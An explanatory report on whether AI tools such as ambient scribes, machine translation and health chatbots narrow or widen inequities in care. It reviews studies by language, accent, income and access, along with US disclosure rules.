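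About 28.5 million people in the US had limited English proficiency in 2024, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026). About half of the adults in this group report facing at least one language barrier in a healthcare setting.

### How an error gets from speech into later care

The review *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how an ambient scribe works in stages. Speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and further processing identifies who said what. A language model then drafts the note, mainly from the transcript.

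An error at one stage usually carries into the next. If the software attributes a doctor's question about chest pain to the patient, the note may list chest pain as a symptom. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described a draft that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's own. The clinicians linked some wrong words to accents or unclear audio, and some mix-ups to the presence of relatives or interpreters.

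Clinicians can correct only the errors they notice. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* distinguishes obvious errors, such as a tooth that is "measly angulated", from plausible ones, such as "upper left canine" for "upper right canine". If a dentist signs a note containing a plausible error, a colleague who relies on the note could treat the wrong tooth.

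### Why less training data causes more errors

Speech recognition combines two kinds of evidence: how well the sound matches some words, and how common those words are. In simplified form, for two possible transcripts A and B:

odds of A over B = (how many times better A fits the sound) × (how many times more common A is)

Suppose a patient says "I can't lie flat", which may be a sign of heart failure, and "I can" is three times as common as "I can't" in the training data. If the software was trained on many recordings of the patient's accent, it can detect the faint final "t", and the sound might fit "can't" ten times better than "can". The odds in favour of "can't" are then 10 × ⅓, or about 3.3 to 1, and the transcript is correct. With few recordings of the accent, the sound might fit "can't" only twice as well. The odds fall to 2 × ⅓, or about 0.7 to 1, and the software writes "I can lie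 flat". The numbers are invented, but they show how the software can choose the more common phrase when the evidence from the sound is weak.

Language models have a similar problem with languages that are rare in their training text. In *Promoting health equity through linguistic justice*, Han, Richardson and colleagues (2026) report that English makes up 30% of ROOTS, a large collection of training text in 46 languages. Bengali has 3.8% as much text as English. A medical collection they examined contains no Arabic, Bengali, Hindi or Portuguese.

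They then gave four models 442 medical exam questions, originally in English or Chinese, in those four languages. Accuracy fell by 0.7% in Portuguese, 4.6% in Hindi, 7.2% in Bengali and 10.3% in Arabic. The amount of text can't fully explain these differences, because ROOTS has about four times as much Arabic as Bengali. Han and colleagues point out that Portuguese resembles Spanish and French, so a model can reuse what it has learned from them. GPT-4o translated the questions, so translation errors may account for some of the drop.

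### Accents and speech impairments

*Accents Still Confuse AI* (2025) found that two widely used speech recognition systems, Whisper and WhisperX, made significantly more errors on clinical text spoken by non-native English speakers. Passing the transcripts through GPT-4o recovered the lost accuracy. However, a model that corrects transcripts may also replace an obvious error with a plausible one, which is harder for a clinician to catch.

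In *AI-generated clinical summaries*, Draper, Leake, Cox and colleagues (2026) found less of a problem in finished notes. They tested one scribe at a simulated primary care clinic in Bristol, run with NHS England. In 70 consultations, they kept the wording the same and changed the accent of the patient or the doctor. Most of the voices were synthetic, with American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents, but people with Irish, Chinese and Nigerian accents spoke some of the patients' lines. Error counts did not differ significantly by accent. Most of the errors were omissions, and the notes rarely contained made-up information.

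The two results can both be right, because a summary can be accurate even if the transcript has several wrong words. Draper and colleagues found recurring transcript errors with accented speech, including missed final sounds that affected negation. Their test was also fairly easy. Every accented voice was intelligible and used a corrected script, whereas someone speaking a second language may hesitate or choose unusual words. With seventy consultations split among so many accents, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

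Speech impairments caused clearer failures. The researchers used public recordings of people with five kinds of impairment and counted the words the scribe transcribed correctly. Its accuracy for cleft palate and vowel disorders did not differ significantly from perfect recognition. Accuracy fell significantly for phonological impairment, in which a speaker leaves out or swaps sounds in a regular pattern, and articulation disorders also caused substantial errors. The recordings were not medical conversations, so the study doesn't show what the resulting notes would look like. A clinic could still reasonably switch off the scribe for a patient whose speech it transcribes badly.

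### Scribes in visits with two languages

When a patient and doctor speak through an interpreter, an AI scribe records both the original words and the interpreter's version. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two differ in meaning. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five scripted visits as patient, doctor and interpreter, with 20 deliberate interpreter errors. The researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes and looked for the errors in the notes.

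One scribe carried over 11 of the interpreters' 20 errors (55%) into its notes, and the other carried over 12 (60%). Most were errors in interpreting patients' speech, where the first scribe carried over 8 of 10 and the second all 10. Of the 10 errors in interpreting doctors' speech, the first carried over 3 and the second 2. In one script, a patient said in Spanish that they felt hot, the interpreter said "sweat", and both scribes' notes recorded sweating.

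These rates don't show that scribes make interpreted visits less safe, because a doctor who speaks no Spanish would also have written down what the interpreter said, and would probably have repeated nearly all of the interpreter's errors in conveying patients' speech. One scribe did better in two cases, recording a wheeze and a yellow crust that the interpreter had left out. But it also added an error when a patient said in Spanish that they did not hear well. The interpreter omitted this, and the scribe's note stated that there were "no other hearing problems".

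A note can mislead even when it leaves out the interpreter's error. In another script, the doctor advised two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six hours, so the study did not count the error as carried over. But the patient would have been told to take up to 6 grams a day, above the usual limit of 4, and anyone reading the note would think the patient had received the correct advice.

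The study used only 20 errors, one language pair and software from August 2025, and it included no English-only visits for comparison. Evidence from real clinics is also limited. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations with 12 Dutch general practitioners, half of which took place before the doctors had a scribe. The doctors' impression was that summaries tended to be worse when patients switched between languages or when several people took part, but the researchers did not score the notes by language.

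Developers can improve results by collecting recordings of the languages and accents their training data lacks. The makers of Sahl AI, a scribe used in Riyadh, trained it on recordings in many Arabic dialects. It turns Arabic or English speech into a note in English. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2026), reviewers scored its accuracy at 4.53 out of 5 for 40 Arabic visits and 4.77 for 15 English ones (p = 0.06). The difference is small, but 15 visits are too few to establish that the scribe works equally well in both languages. Some of the researchers also work for the developer.

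If software could flag its own weak passages, a person could check those first, but *Language-dependent diagnostic safety of medical AI systems* suggests that one common method of flagging them fails. A score based on how predictable the text was to the model that wrote it separated wrong output from right output barely better than chance, and sometimes worse. In the same study, physicians edited nearly every record, but records that went through Thai needed heavier correction than those that went through English (59.0% against 50.7% on the study's measure of the amount of editing needed).

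### Written translation

The best figures on harmful errors come from Seattle Children's Hospital. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions given to families there and divided them into 148 sections. Professional translators scored each section without knowing whether a person or software had translated it. An error counted as clinically important if it could harm the patient, or impair or delay care. Examples include "test tube" for a feeding tube and an omitted instruction to take rescue medicine.

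| Language | Sections with a clinically important error, software | Sections with a clinically important error, professional |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Professionals made errors too, and 20 of their 34 complete Chinese instructions contained at least one important error. But the software was much worse in every language except Spanish. The software was Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, which is built only for translation, so these error rates don't apply directly to language models. The hospital had also briefly tried a language model but preferred Azure, partly because its informatics leaders feared that a language model would invent content.

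In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) tested a language model, a November 2024 version of ChatGPT-4o. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated translations of 20 texts from another children's hospital on a scale of 1 to 5. In Armenian, ChatGPT scored 2.4 for overall quality and professional translators scored 3.6. The Somali translations were also poor, and the Chinese and Arabic ones were somewhat below professional standard. Spanish and Bengali translations were comparable to professional work, which is surprising for Bengali because it is underrepresented in training data. So a hospital can't predict translation quality just from how common a language is online.

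Brewster and colleagues also had professional linguists correct ChatGPT's drafts. The edited versions matched or beat fully professional translations for overall quality in all six languages, and took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for the professional translations. In Armenian, where the drafts were worst, editing saved only 1.8 minutes (11.2 against 13.0).

Models from late 2025 look much better. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 by having them translate 22 leaflets on vaccines and cancer into eight languages. The models then translated the results back into English, and software scored how close the meaning was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Average scores were almost identical for common languages (0.948) and rare ones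 (0.952), and Haitian Creole scored as well as Spanish.

This is good evidence that the newer models can produce sensible text in these languages, but weak evidence about whether they avoid dangerous errors. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of score may miss a wrong dose or a change from "take" to "do not take", because most of the sentence stays the same. No bilingual clinician checked the translations. The leaflets were also polished public documents that the models may have seen in training, unlike a hurried doctor's instructions. On a separate measure of agreement with professional translations, the rare languages did score lower (0.837 against 0.879).

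*OpenWHO* (2025) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash translated health material into rare languages better than an older translation system did, but every model still scored lower in those languages than in common ones. At Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, Jue and the hospital's interpreters found that ChatGPT and Google Translate invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. That experiment was small and undated, and current models may do better.

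### Spoken interpreting

Live interpreting is harder to automate because the software must recognise speech, translate it and speak the result, with no time for anyone to correct it. *There's not an APP for That* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared Google Translate's voice function with qualified medical interpreters in six languages, using 14 passages of doctors' speech from real visits. A clinician judged 33.3% of the app's versions clinically wrong, compared with 4.8% of the interpreters'. The app's error rate was 14.3% in Spanish and Vietnamese, 50.0% in Swahili and 57.1% in Burmese.

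Each language had 14 passages, so a single passage changes a rate by 7 percentage points. The paper also lists eight clinical errors in Burmese but only four language errors, even though the clinician was supposed to review only passages that language reviewers had already marked as wrong. The exact rates are therefore unreliable, though the overall gap between the app and the interpreters is large.

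A purpose-built system did better in Spanish. Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LingualAI*, tested an app developed at their own institution, UTHealth Houston, using scripted ear, nose and throat visits. Bilingual clinicians rated recordings without being told which came from the app. The app scored 4.70 out of 5 for accuracy of meaning and certified interpreters scored 4.82, a gap within the margin the researchers had set in advance for judging the app no worse. The app fell outside that margin on clarity (4.36 against 4.88) and fluency (3.72 against 4.86). The study did not report a rate of harmful errors, and the scripted visits lacked the interruptions and background noise of a real clinic.

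### The US rule on human review

US regulations restrict the use of unchecked machine translation. Under eCFR's *§ 92.201 Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of Title 45 of the federal code, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of these cases:

- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
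- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions would normally meet at least one of these conditions. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes, and was still in force on 20 July 2026. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports that the health department justified the rule by citing studies that found unacceptably high error rates. Those studies predate the current models.

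A separate 2026 rule could weaken protection indirectly. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) covers HHS's decision to stop treating unequal results alone as evidence of discrimination under Title VI, the civil rights law on race and national origin. The duty to have translations reviewed does not depend on proof of unequal results, but the change could make it harder to challenge a tool that works worse in Somali than in Spanish even when its translations are reviewed as required.

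The rule fits written text better than speech, because a bilingual professional would have to join the conversation to review each sentence before the patient hears it, and that person could interpret instead. A clinic must offer a qualified interpreter whenever interpreting is required, but Mondaq's *AI in healthcare translation and interpretive services* argues that the regulations neither clearly cover nor exclude AI for this work.

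Human review can also delay help. Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest that requiring it may limit access for patients whose languages have few qualified translators, although they accept that their data can't justify relaxing the requirement. They cite official guidance from 2024 that allows unreviewed machine translation in urgent circumstances if a qualified translator checks it as soon as practicable. The patient may act on the translation before it is checked, so the clinic also needs a way to reach them with a correction.

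### What would the patient have had instead?

The studies above mostly compare software with professionals, but many patients have no professional help when they need it. Martos and colleagues report that written translations commonly take several days, and *Operationalizing machine-assisted translation in healthcare* says that discharge instructions are rarely translated in time. Patients who prefer another language also wait longer for portal replies. Faster editing may not solve these delays, since a translator needs only about 17 minutes for a short text. Most of a several-day wait must come from cost, staffing and arranging the work.

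Where a professional is available in time, replacing them with software would be a poor choice in most languages tested. It could also widen gaps between languages. In the Seattle results, the rate of sections with important errors was 6 percentage points higher in Somali than in Spanish with professional translation and 85 points higher with software, so the gap was 79 points wider with software. Spanish-speaking families would have been little worse off with software, so a hospital that checked only Spanish would have missed the harm to Somali-speaking families.

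Counting translation errors is misleading when the alternative is an English handout, which has no translation errors but which the patient may not understand at all. A better measure is whether the patient knows what to do afterwards, and none of these comparisons measured that. A rough translation of an appointment time is probably better than nothing, but a mistranslated insulin dose could be more dangerous than no translation because the patient might take it.

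Other patients rely on relatives. The federal rule allows clinics to use a child as an interpreter only temporarily in an emergency, and sets narrow conditions for using adults. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research in which untrained interpreters, including relatives, made more clinically important errors than professionals. An app might do better than an untrained relative, particularly in Spanish, and would spare a child from translating a parent's diagnosis. The studies here did not compare apps with untrained relatives, and they don't show whether clinics book fewer interpreters once an app is available. If clinics do, some patients would be worse off even if the app helps others.

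### Barriers that translation does not remove

An accurate translation can still be too hard to read. The English instructions in Brewster's study were at a 10th- to 12th-grade level, and a faithful translation keeps the long sentences and technical terms. Vocabulary also varies within a language. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, reviewers flagged only one translation, because of a problem with regional Spanish words. Anyaegbuna and colleagues did not separate standard written Arabic from the dialects that most Arabic-speaking patients use.

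In *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, Briva-Iglesias (2026) warns that fluent text can hide errors and make it unclear who is responsible for them. A patient who can't read the English original is unlikely to spot a mistake.

Some barriers to using these tools have little to do with language. Accurate translation won't help a patient who is afraid to type their symptoms into an app. In *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients use US healthcare, such as caseworkers and interpreters, and showed them sketches of possible AI tools. The interviewees raised patients' low digital skills, unreliable access to technology and reluctance to disclose sensitive information. They also worried that AI could displace the human company that patients value. The researchers did not interview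 patients, and the tools were hypothetical.

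## Who gets and uses these tools, and could they narrow gaps in care?

In the US, people with high incomes and university degrees are the most likely to ask a chatbot about their health. Black and Hispanic adults are somewhat more likely to do so than White adults. Chatbots could narrow some gaps in care, particularly for people who can't see a doctor. But in a randomised study of models from 2024, people who used a chatbot made no better decisions than people who looked things up in their usual way.

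### Who uses chatbots for health questions?

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. The survey found that 34% of adults were users, meaning that they ever turn to a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons, such as finding the cause of a symptom or understanding a lab result.

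| Characteristic | Group with the highest use | Group with the lowest use |
|---|---|---|
| Family income | Upper, 48% | Lower, 28% |
| Education | Four-year degree, 44% | High school or less, 23% |
| Race or ethnicity | Asian (English speakers only), 56% | White, 29% |
| Age | 18 to 29, 44% | 65 or over, 17% |

Use was 39% among Hispanic adults and 35% among Black adults. Older people generally need the most care, yet they used chatbots the least.

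The income gap may be smaller for regular use. A May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. The figure was about three in ten at every level of income and education, although KFF's summary describes use as more common among people with higher incomes or more education. Pew counted people who ever use a chatbot for health, so richer people might be more likely to have tried one but not much more likely to use one regularly.

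Uninsured adults are more likely than insured adults to ask AI about their physical or mental health. In data KFF collected in February and March 2026, 40% of uninsured adults had done so in the past year, compared with 31% of insured adults, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. Mental health accounts for most of this difference. KFF (2026) reports that 30% of uninsured adults and 14% of insured adults had asked about mental health, while use for physical health did not differ by insurance or race. Uninsured people also tend to be younger, which explains some of the gap.

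Poorer users more often turn to a chatbot because they can't afford a doctor. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026) describes a Gallup survey of 5,660 adults in late 2025. Among recent users earning less than $24,000 a year, 32% said they had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those earning $180,000 or more.

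Patients have less choice about tools that hospitals buy, such as ambient scribes and draft replies. If well-funded hospitals buy them first, any benefits and errors will reach patients later at rural hospitals and at "safety-net" hospitals, which treat many people without insurance. National adoption figures can hide this divide. The figure for scribes covers only hospitals that use Epic, so it can't be applied to a small hospital with a cheaper record system.

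### The digital inverse care law

In 1971, Julian Tudor Hart, a general practitioner in Wales, proposed the "inverse care law", which holds that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most. Poor areas have more illness, but doctors have reasons to work elsewhere. Tudor Hart argued that the effect was strongest where market forces had the most influence on care.

Liu and Liu (2026) write in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* that health chatbot companies may reserve their more capable models and more personalised features for paying subscribers. People with the greatest health needs could then get the weaker free version, while better-off people get the stronger one. Liu and Liu add that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy, meaning they struggle to understand and use health information. These users would find it hardest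 to notice a weaker model's mistakes.

This is a prediction about who will get which model. Pew's figures on income, education and age fit the broader pattern of lower use where need is high, but its figures on race and KFF's figures on insurance don't. The surveys also don't show which version of a chatbot people used, so two people who both count as users may be getting advice of different quality.

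Better access to a stronger model also matters only if it leads people to better decisions.

### What happened when people used chatbots to make decisions?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common problems that someone might notice at home. For each, they agreed on the right next step from five options, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

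The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth, a control group, could use any source they would normally use at home. Most people in the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service site. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 answers.

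The models did much better alone than when people used them. Given the full scenarios, the models chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases on average. People using those models chose it in at most 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. But with 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a difference of about five percentage points in either direction.

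The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher than those of chatbot users. If about a third of chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group would have. The table shows where the models' knowledge was lost.

| Stage | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% to 73.2%, depending on the model |
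| Participant's final answer | At most 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The person added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model might suggest.

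The second loss occurred when people chose among the model's suggestions. A model typically mentioned about two conditions, and only 34% of all the conditions mentioned were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 39% were relevant, so people were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

Some of the models' advice was also wrong. Two people sent the same model very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

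Replacing the participants with simulated patients would have hidden much of the problem. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right next step in 57.3%. Many audits of medical chatbots use simulated patients because they are cheap, and may therefore overestimate how well real people would do.

The study provides less evidence about gaps between social groups. The researchers asked participants about their education and English fluency but analysed these factors in a supplement, and the main results compare only the four study groups as wholes. They did not list health literacy among their measures. A breakdown by education would also be imprecise. With 150 answers from less educated people in each study group, for instance, the study could miss a difference of about 11 points. All participants spoke English and had signed up to a website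 for paid research, so people who rarely go online were probably missing.

The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine symptoms. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or panic and leave more out. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But ChatGPT Health, a more recent product, still underestimated the urgency of about half of the clear emergencies in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

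The result is mildly reassuring about the digital inverse care law. Tested without users, GPT-4o chose the right next step 64.7% of the time and Llama 3 only 48.8%, yet neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. If the weak point is the conversation between user and model, a paid model that scores higher on medical questions may give its subscribers only a small advantage, though a paid model that converses better with users would be a bigger concern.

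### The case that chatbots narrow gaps

Supporters of health chatbots can argue that people with the worst access to care have the most to gain, because a chatbot may be the only way for someone without a family doctor to get a specific question answered that night. In the Gallup survey, 42% of recent users wanted help outside normal hours, and 16% had been unable to get access to a provider. In KFF's March poll, 38% of users under 30 said a major reason for using these tools was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment.

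A chatbot may also help people who have been treated badly. In the Gallup survey, 21% of recent users turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them, or made them feel that way, and 18% because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. Groups that face more stigma could benefit more from a private source of advice, as long as the chatbot doesn't stereotype them too.

Chatbots can also help patients get more from the care they already receive. About a fifth of US adults use one to understand lab results, and 22% to learn more about a diagnosis from their doctor, according to Kikuchi and colleagues. A patient who understands a diagnosis can ask better questions and may be harder to dismiss. In the Gallup survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident about talking to a provider. Short messages from Massachusetts patients reached a doctor less often than long ones,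 a disadvantage that chatbots might reduce by helping patients write fuller messages.

For *More than Decision Support*, Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026) asked 25 patients with various conditions to keep diaries for four weeks, and then interviewed them. The patients used language models to understand medical terms, communicate with clinicians, negotiate decisions about their treatment and get emotional support. Cao and colleagues conclude that this gave patients more power in their dealings with clinicians.

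The diaries show how a chatbot could help, but the study had no comparison group and was too small to compare rich and poor patients. The survey answers are also people's own impressions, and someone can feel more confident after reading bad advice. In the Gallup survey, 11% of recent users said AI had recommended something they believed was unsafe.

People without a doctor can usually still search the internet, which is the main difficulty for this argument. In Bean's study, people who used ordinary websites did as well as chatbot users at choosing what to do, and better at identifying the problem. If the same is true of people without a doctor, a chatbot adds little to what they could already find. But the control group had a free, well-written health service website, and all of them could search in English. A chatbot might add much more for someone who reads poorly, or whose language has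 few good health websites. A trial could test this by randomly assigning patients in areas with few clinicians to a chatbot or ordinary web search, and reporting the results by income, education and language.

### Using models to find human bias

Language models could also narrow gaps by revealing where people treat patients unequally. Researchers have tried using them to detect stigmatising language in medical records and differences in triage between men and women.

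Software that finds stigmatising phrases as a clinician writes a note could let the clinician replace them before a colleague or another model uses the note. George Mason University's *Can AI help make medical records less biased?* describes a test of several models by the nurse scientist Teenu Xavier and colleagues, published in April 2026. The largest model correctly labelled 94% of stigmatising text but only 47% of other text. The smallest correctly labelled only 2% of stigmatising text but 99.7% of other text.

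Neither the largest nor the smallest model would be much use in a clinic. Suppose 100 of 1,000 notes contain stigmatising language. The largest model would flag 94 of them, along with 477 harmless notes. Only about one warning in six would be correct, so clinicians would soon ignore the warnings. The smallest model would miss 98 of the 100.

Giving the models an example of stigmatising language improved accuracy in every case. Larger models did better at low temperature settings, and smaller ones at high settings. Accuracy was 69% for emergency notes and 56% for plans of care. The models made errors most often on long, dense notes, where they misclassified neutral descriptions of complex illness as judgemental.

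These mistakes would also distort measurements of bias across a hospital. If one group of patients had more complicated illnesses, the software would wrongly flag more of their notes. It could then report a disparity in language that was caused by a difference in health. A hospital would need people to check a sample of notes from each group before trusting the comparison.

Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, used a model as an imitation of the nurses at Bordeaux University Hospital in France. Their method has three steps:

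1. Train a model on past emergency visits until it can predict the urgency score that the nurse recorded.
2. Make a copy of each new record with the patient's sex switched, in both the text and the sex field, leaving the medical details alone.
3. Have the trained model score both versions. A consistent difference suggests that nurses may have scored men and women differently.

The team had more than 140,000 visits and used about half for testing. The model's agreement with the recorded scores was within the range other studies report between human experts. A doctor and a researcher also checked 500 of the switched French records and found that the switch had not changed the clinical facts in any of them.

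The female version was 1.1 percentage points more likely than the male version to get the less urgent score, a net 11 patients in every 1,000. The difference was 2.2 points when the researchers repeated the method with US hospital records. In both countries it was largest for patients of intermediate urgency, where a nurse has the most room for judgement. The difference disappeared when the team retrained the model on records without any sign of the patient's sex.

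This small difference may not have come from the nurses. The model had learned from a vast amount of other text before it saw any hospital records, and some of the bias could have come from that text. Guerra-Adames and colleagues found that the pattern varied with whether the nurse and the patient were of the same sex, which suggests that the model did pick up something about the nurses' decisions. But the model was also sensitive to the editing. When the researchers switched only the wording and left the sex field alone, scores became more urgent on balance by 10 to 12 points, about ten times the size of the main result, whether the switch was from male to female or the reverse.

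The method could also miss bias. If a nurse plays down a woman's pain in the note, the switched copy will describe a man with the same played-down pain, and both will get the same score. Guerra-Adames and colleagues describe the work as a feasibility test that generates hypotheses about nurses' behaviour, not proof. A hospital could use the method to choose which decisions clinicians should review.

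### Can something that helps everyone widen a gap?

It can, if the better-off group uses it more. A group's average gain is

gain for the group = share who use the tool × average gain per user

The table combines this with Pew's figures on use by income. The gains per user are invented, and represent the increase in the percentage of health decisions people get right.

| Gain per upper-income user | Gain per lower-income user | Gain for upper-income group (48% use) | Gain for lower-income group (28% use) | Absolute gap |
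|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 5 points | 2.4 | 1.4 | Widens by 1.0 |
| 5 points | 10 points | 2.4 | 2.8 | Narrows by 0.4 |
| −5 points | −5 points | −2.4 | −1.4 | Narrows by 1.0 |

At these rates of use, lower-income users would have to gain at least 1.7 times as much as upper-income users to keep the gap from widening. If KFF's figures for monthly use are the better guide, the two groups use chatbots about equally, and any extra gain for poorer users would narrow the gap. For Black and White adults, the calculation favours narrowing, because 35% of Black adults and 29% of White adults use chatbots. In the last row, the gap narrows only because the chatbot gives everyone bad advice and richer people use it more, so the narrowing should not count as a success.

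Poorer users could plausibly gain more, since they more often lack a doctor to ask, but they could also gain less. In KFF's May poll, people with degrees and higher incomes were more confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot, though they may not actually be better at it. The MIT studies found that models' advice changed with typos and tone, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that one older model gave condescending answers to users described as less educated. No study described here has measured how much users in each income group gain, so it is unknown whether the tools narrow or widen gaps overall.

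Clinics and public health agencies can get more of the people who need help to use a chatbot by making it free and offering it in several languages. They can also increase how much each user benefits by designing the chatbot to ask about symptoms users haven't mentioned.

### A stopgap or a permanent substitute?

A chatbot that helps people who can't see a doctor now could also make it easier to leave them without one later. A health service might count chatbot conversations as access to care and put off hiring, which would leave poor areas with software in place of the doctors that rich areas have. Liu and Liu raise a related worry that individual patients may come to rely on a chatbot and lose contact with a clinician who knows them.

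Most users have not made this switch. In the Gallup survey, 84% of recent users had still seen a provider, and more than half used AI for their own research before or after seeing a doctor. But 14% had skipped a visit because of what AI told them. West Health projects that this represents about 14 million Americans, although 14% of the 66 million users it reports is about 9 million.

Skipping a visit is sometimes the right decision, and the money and time saved matter most to people who have little of either. But participants in Bean's study tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, whether or not they used a chatbot. People who can't easily pay for a visit also have a stronger reason to believe a reassuring answer. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports slightly higher trust in AI health information among people without regular access to care.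 These people are also less able to check the answer with a doctor.

People may be more likely to use AI in place of professional care for mental health than for physical health. In KFF's March poll, 58% of people who asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42% of those who asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Uninsured adults were twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about mental health. Many of them might not have seen a professional anyway, and the poll can't distinguish them from people who would have seen one if they hadn't used a chatbot.

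Withholding chatbots from places that lack doctors would not bring doctors there, and people would keep using general-purpose chatbots anyway. The risk that chatbots permanently replace clinicians is therefore a better reason to monitor people's care than to deny them the tools. A health service that introduces a chatbot in a poor area could count appointments with clinicians separately from chatbot conversations. If appointments fell there but not in richer areas, and patients' health did not improve, the chatbot would have become a substitute for care.

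## What does transparency require, and does it protect patients?

Transparency protects patients only if someone uses the information to change their care, and there is little evidence that this happens. A US regulation requires makers of certified medical-record software to tell hospitals how they built and tested their predictive tools, but this requirement ends on 28 December 2026. California requires clinics to tell patients when a language model wrote a clinical message, unless a licensed professional reviewed it. Neither rule requires anyone to publish how the tools affect different groups of patients.

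### How could disclosure narrow a gap?

| Who gets the information | What they learn | How it could reduce inequity |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | How the developer built and tested the model | Staff reject a tool that works badly for some of their patients, or limit its use |
| The patient | That a model wrote the text | The patient questions a doubtful answer or asks for a person |
| The public | How results differ between groups | Researchers, patients or regulators find a gap and press the hospital to close it |

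If a developer discloses that its translation tool makes many errors in Somali, a hospital could keep human translators for Somali and use the tool only for Spanish. But someone at the hospital has to read the disclosure, know that the hospital serves Somali-speaking families, and have the authority to restrict the tool. Disclosure achieves much less if the hospital has no human translators.

A notice telling patients that a language model was used helps most if they can read it, judge the answer and get through to a person. If better-off patients are more likely to call the clinic after seeing the notice, it could widen the gap between them and poorer patients.

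### What a model card had to contain

A model card is a structured description of a model's data, intended use, performance and limits. The federal version came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies medical-record software. Certification is voluntary, but nearly all non-federal acute care hospitals use certified software, according to a letter from the California Department of Justice (2026).

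In January 2024, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-1. It applied to "predictive" tools, meaning software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to support decisions. From January 2025, certified developers that supplied such tools had to describe each one under 31 headings, called source attributes, including who paid for it, whom it is for and its known risks. They also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

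ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists all 31 attributes. Eleven directly concern fairness or patients' demographic and social characteristics, and developers could mark five of those as unavailable.

| What the card described | Could the developer answer "not available"? |
|---|---|
| Whether the tool uses race, language, sex and similar data as inputs | No |
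| How well the training data represent different groups | No |
| The developer's approach to making the output fair | No |
| The developer's approach to reducing bias | No |
| Fairness in test data from the same source as the training data | No |
| How, and how often, someone monitors fairness | No |
| Where anyone has assessed the tool's fairness using outside data | Yes |
| How well those outside data represent different groups | Yes |
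| Fairness in data from a different source | Yes |
| Fairness in local data | Yes |
| How often the developer corrects the tool after finding a fairness problem | Yes |

The entry a hospital most needs, on whether the tool is fair to that hospital's own patients, is optional. A tool can pass a test on data from the hospitals where it was developed and still fail at a hospital whose patients speak other languages.

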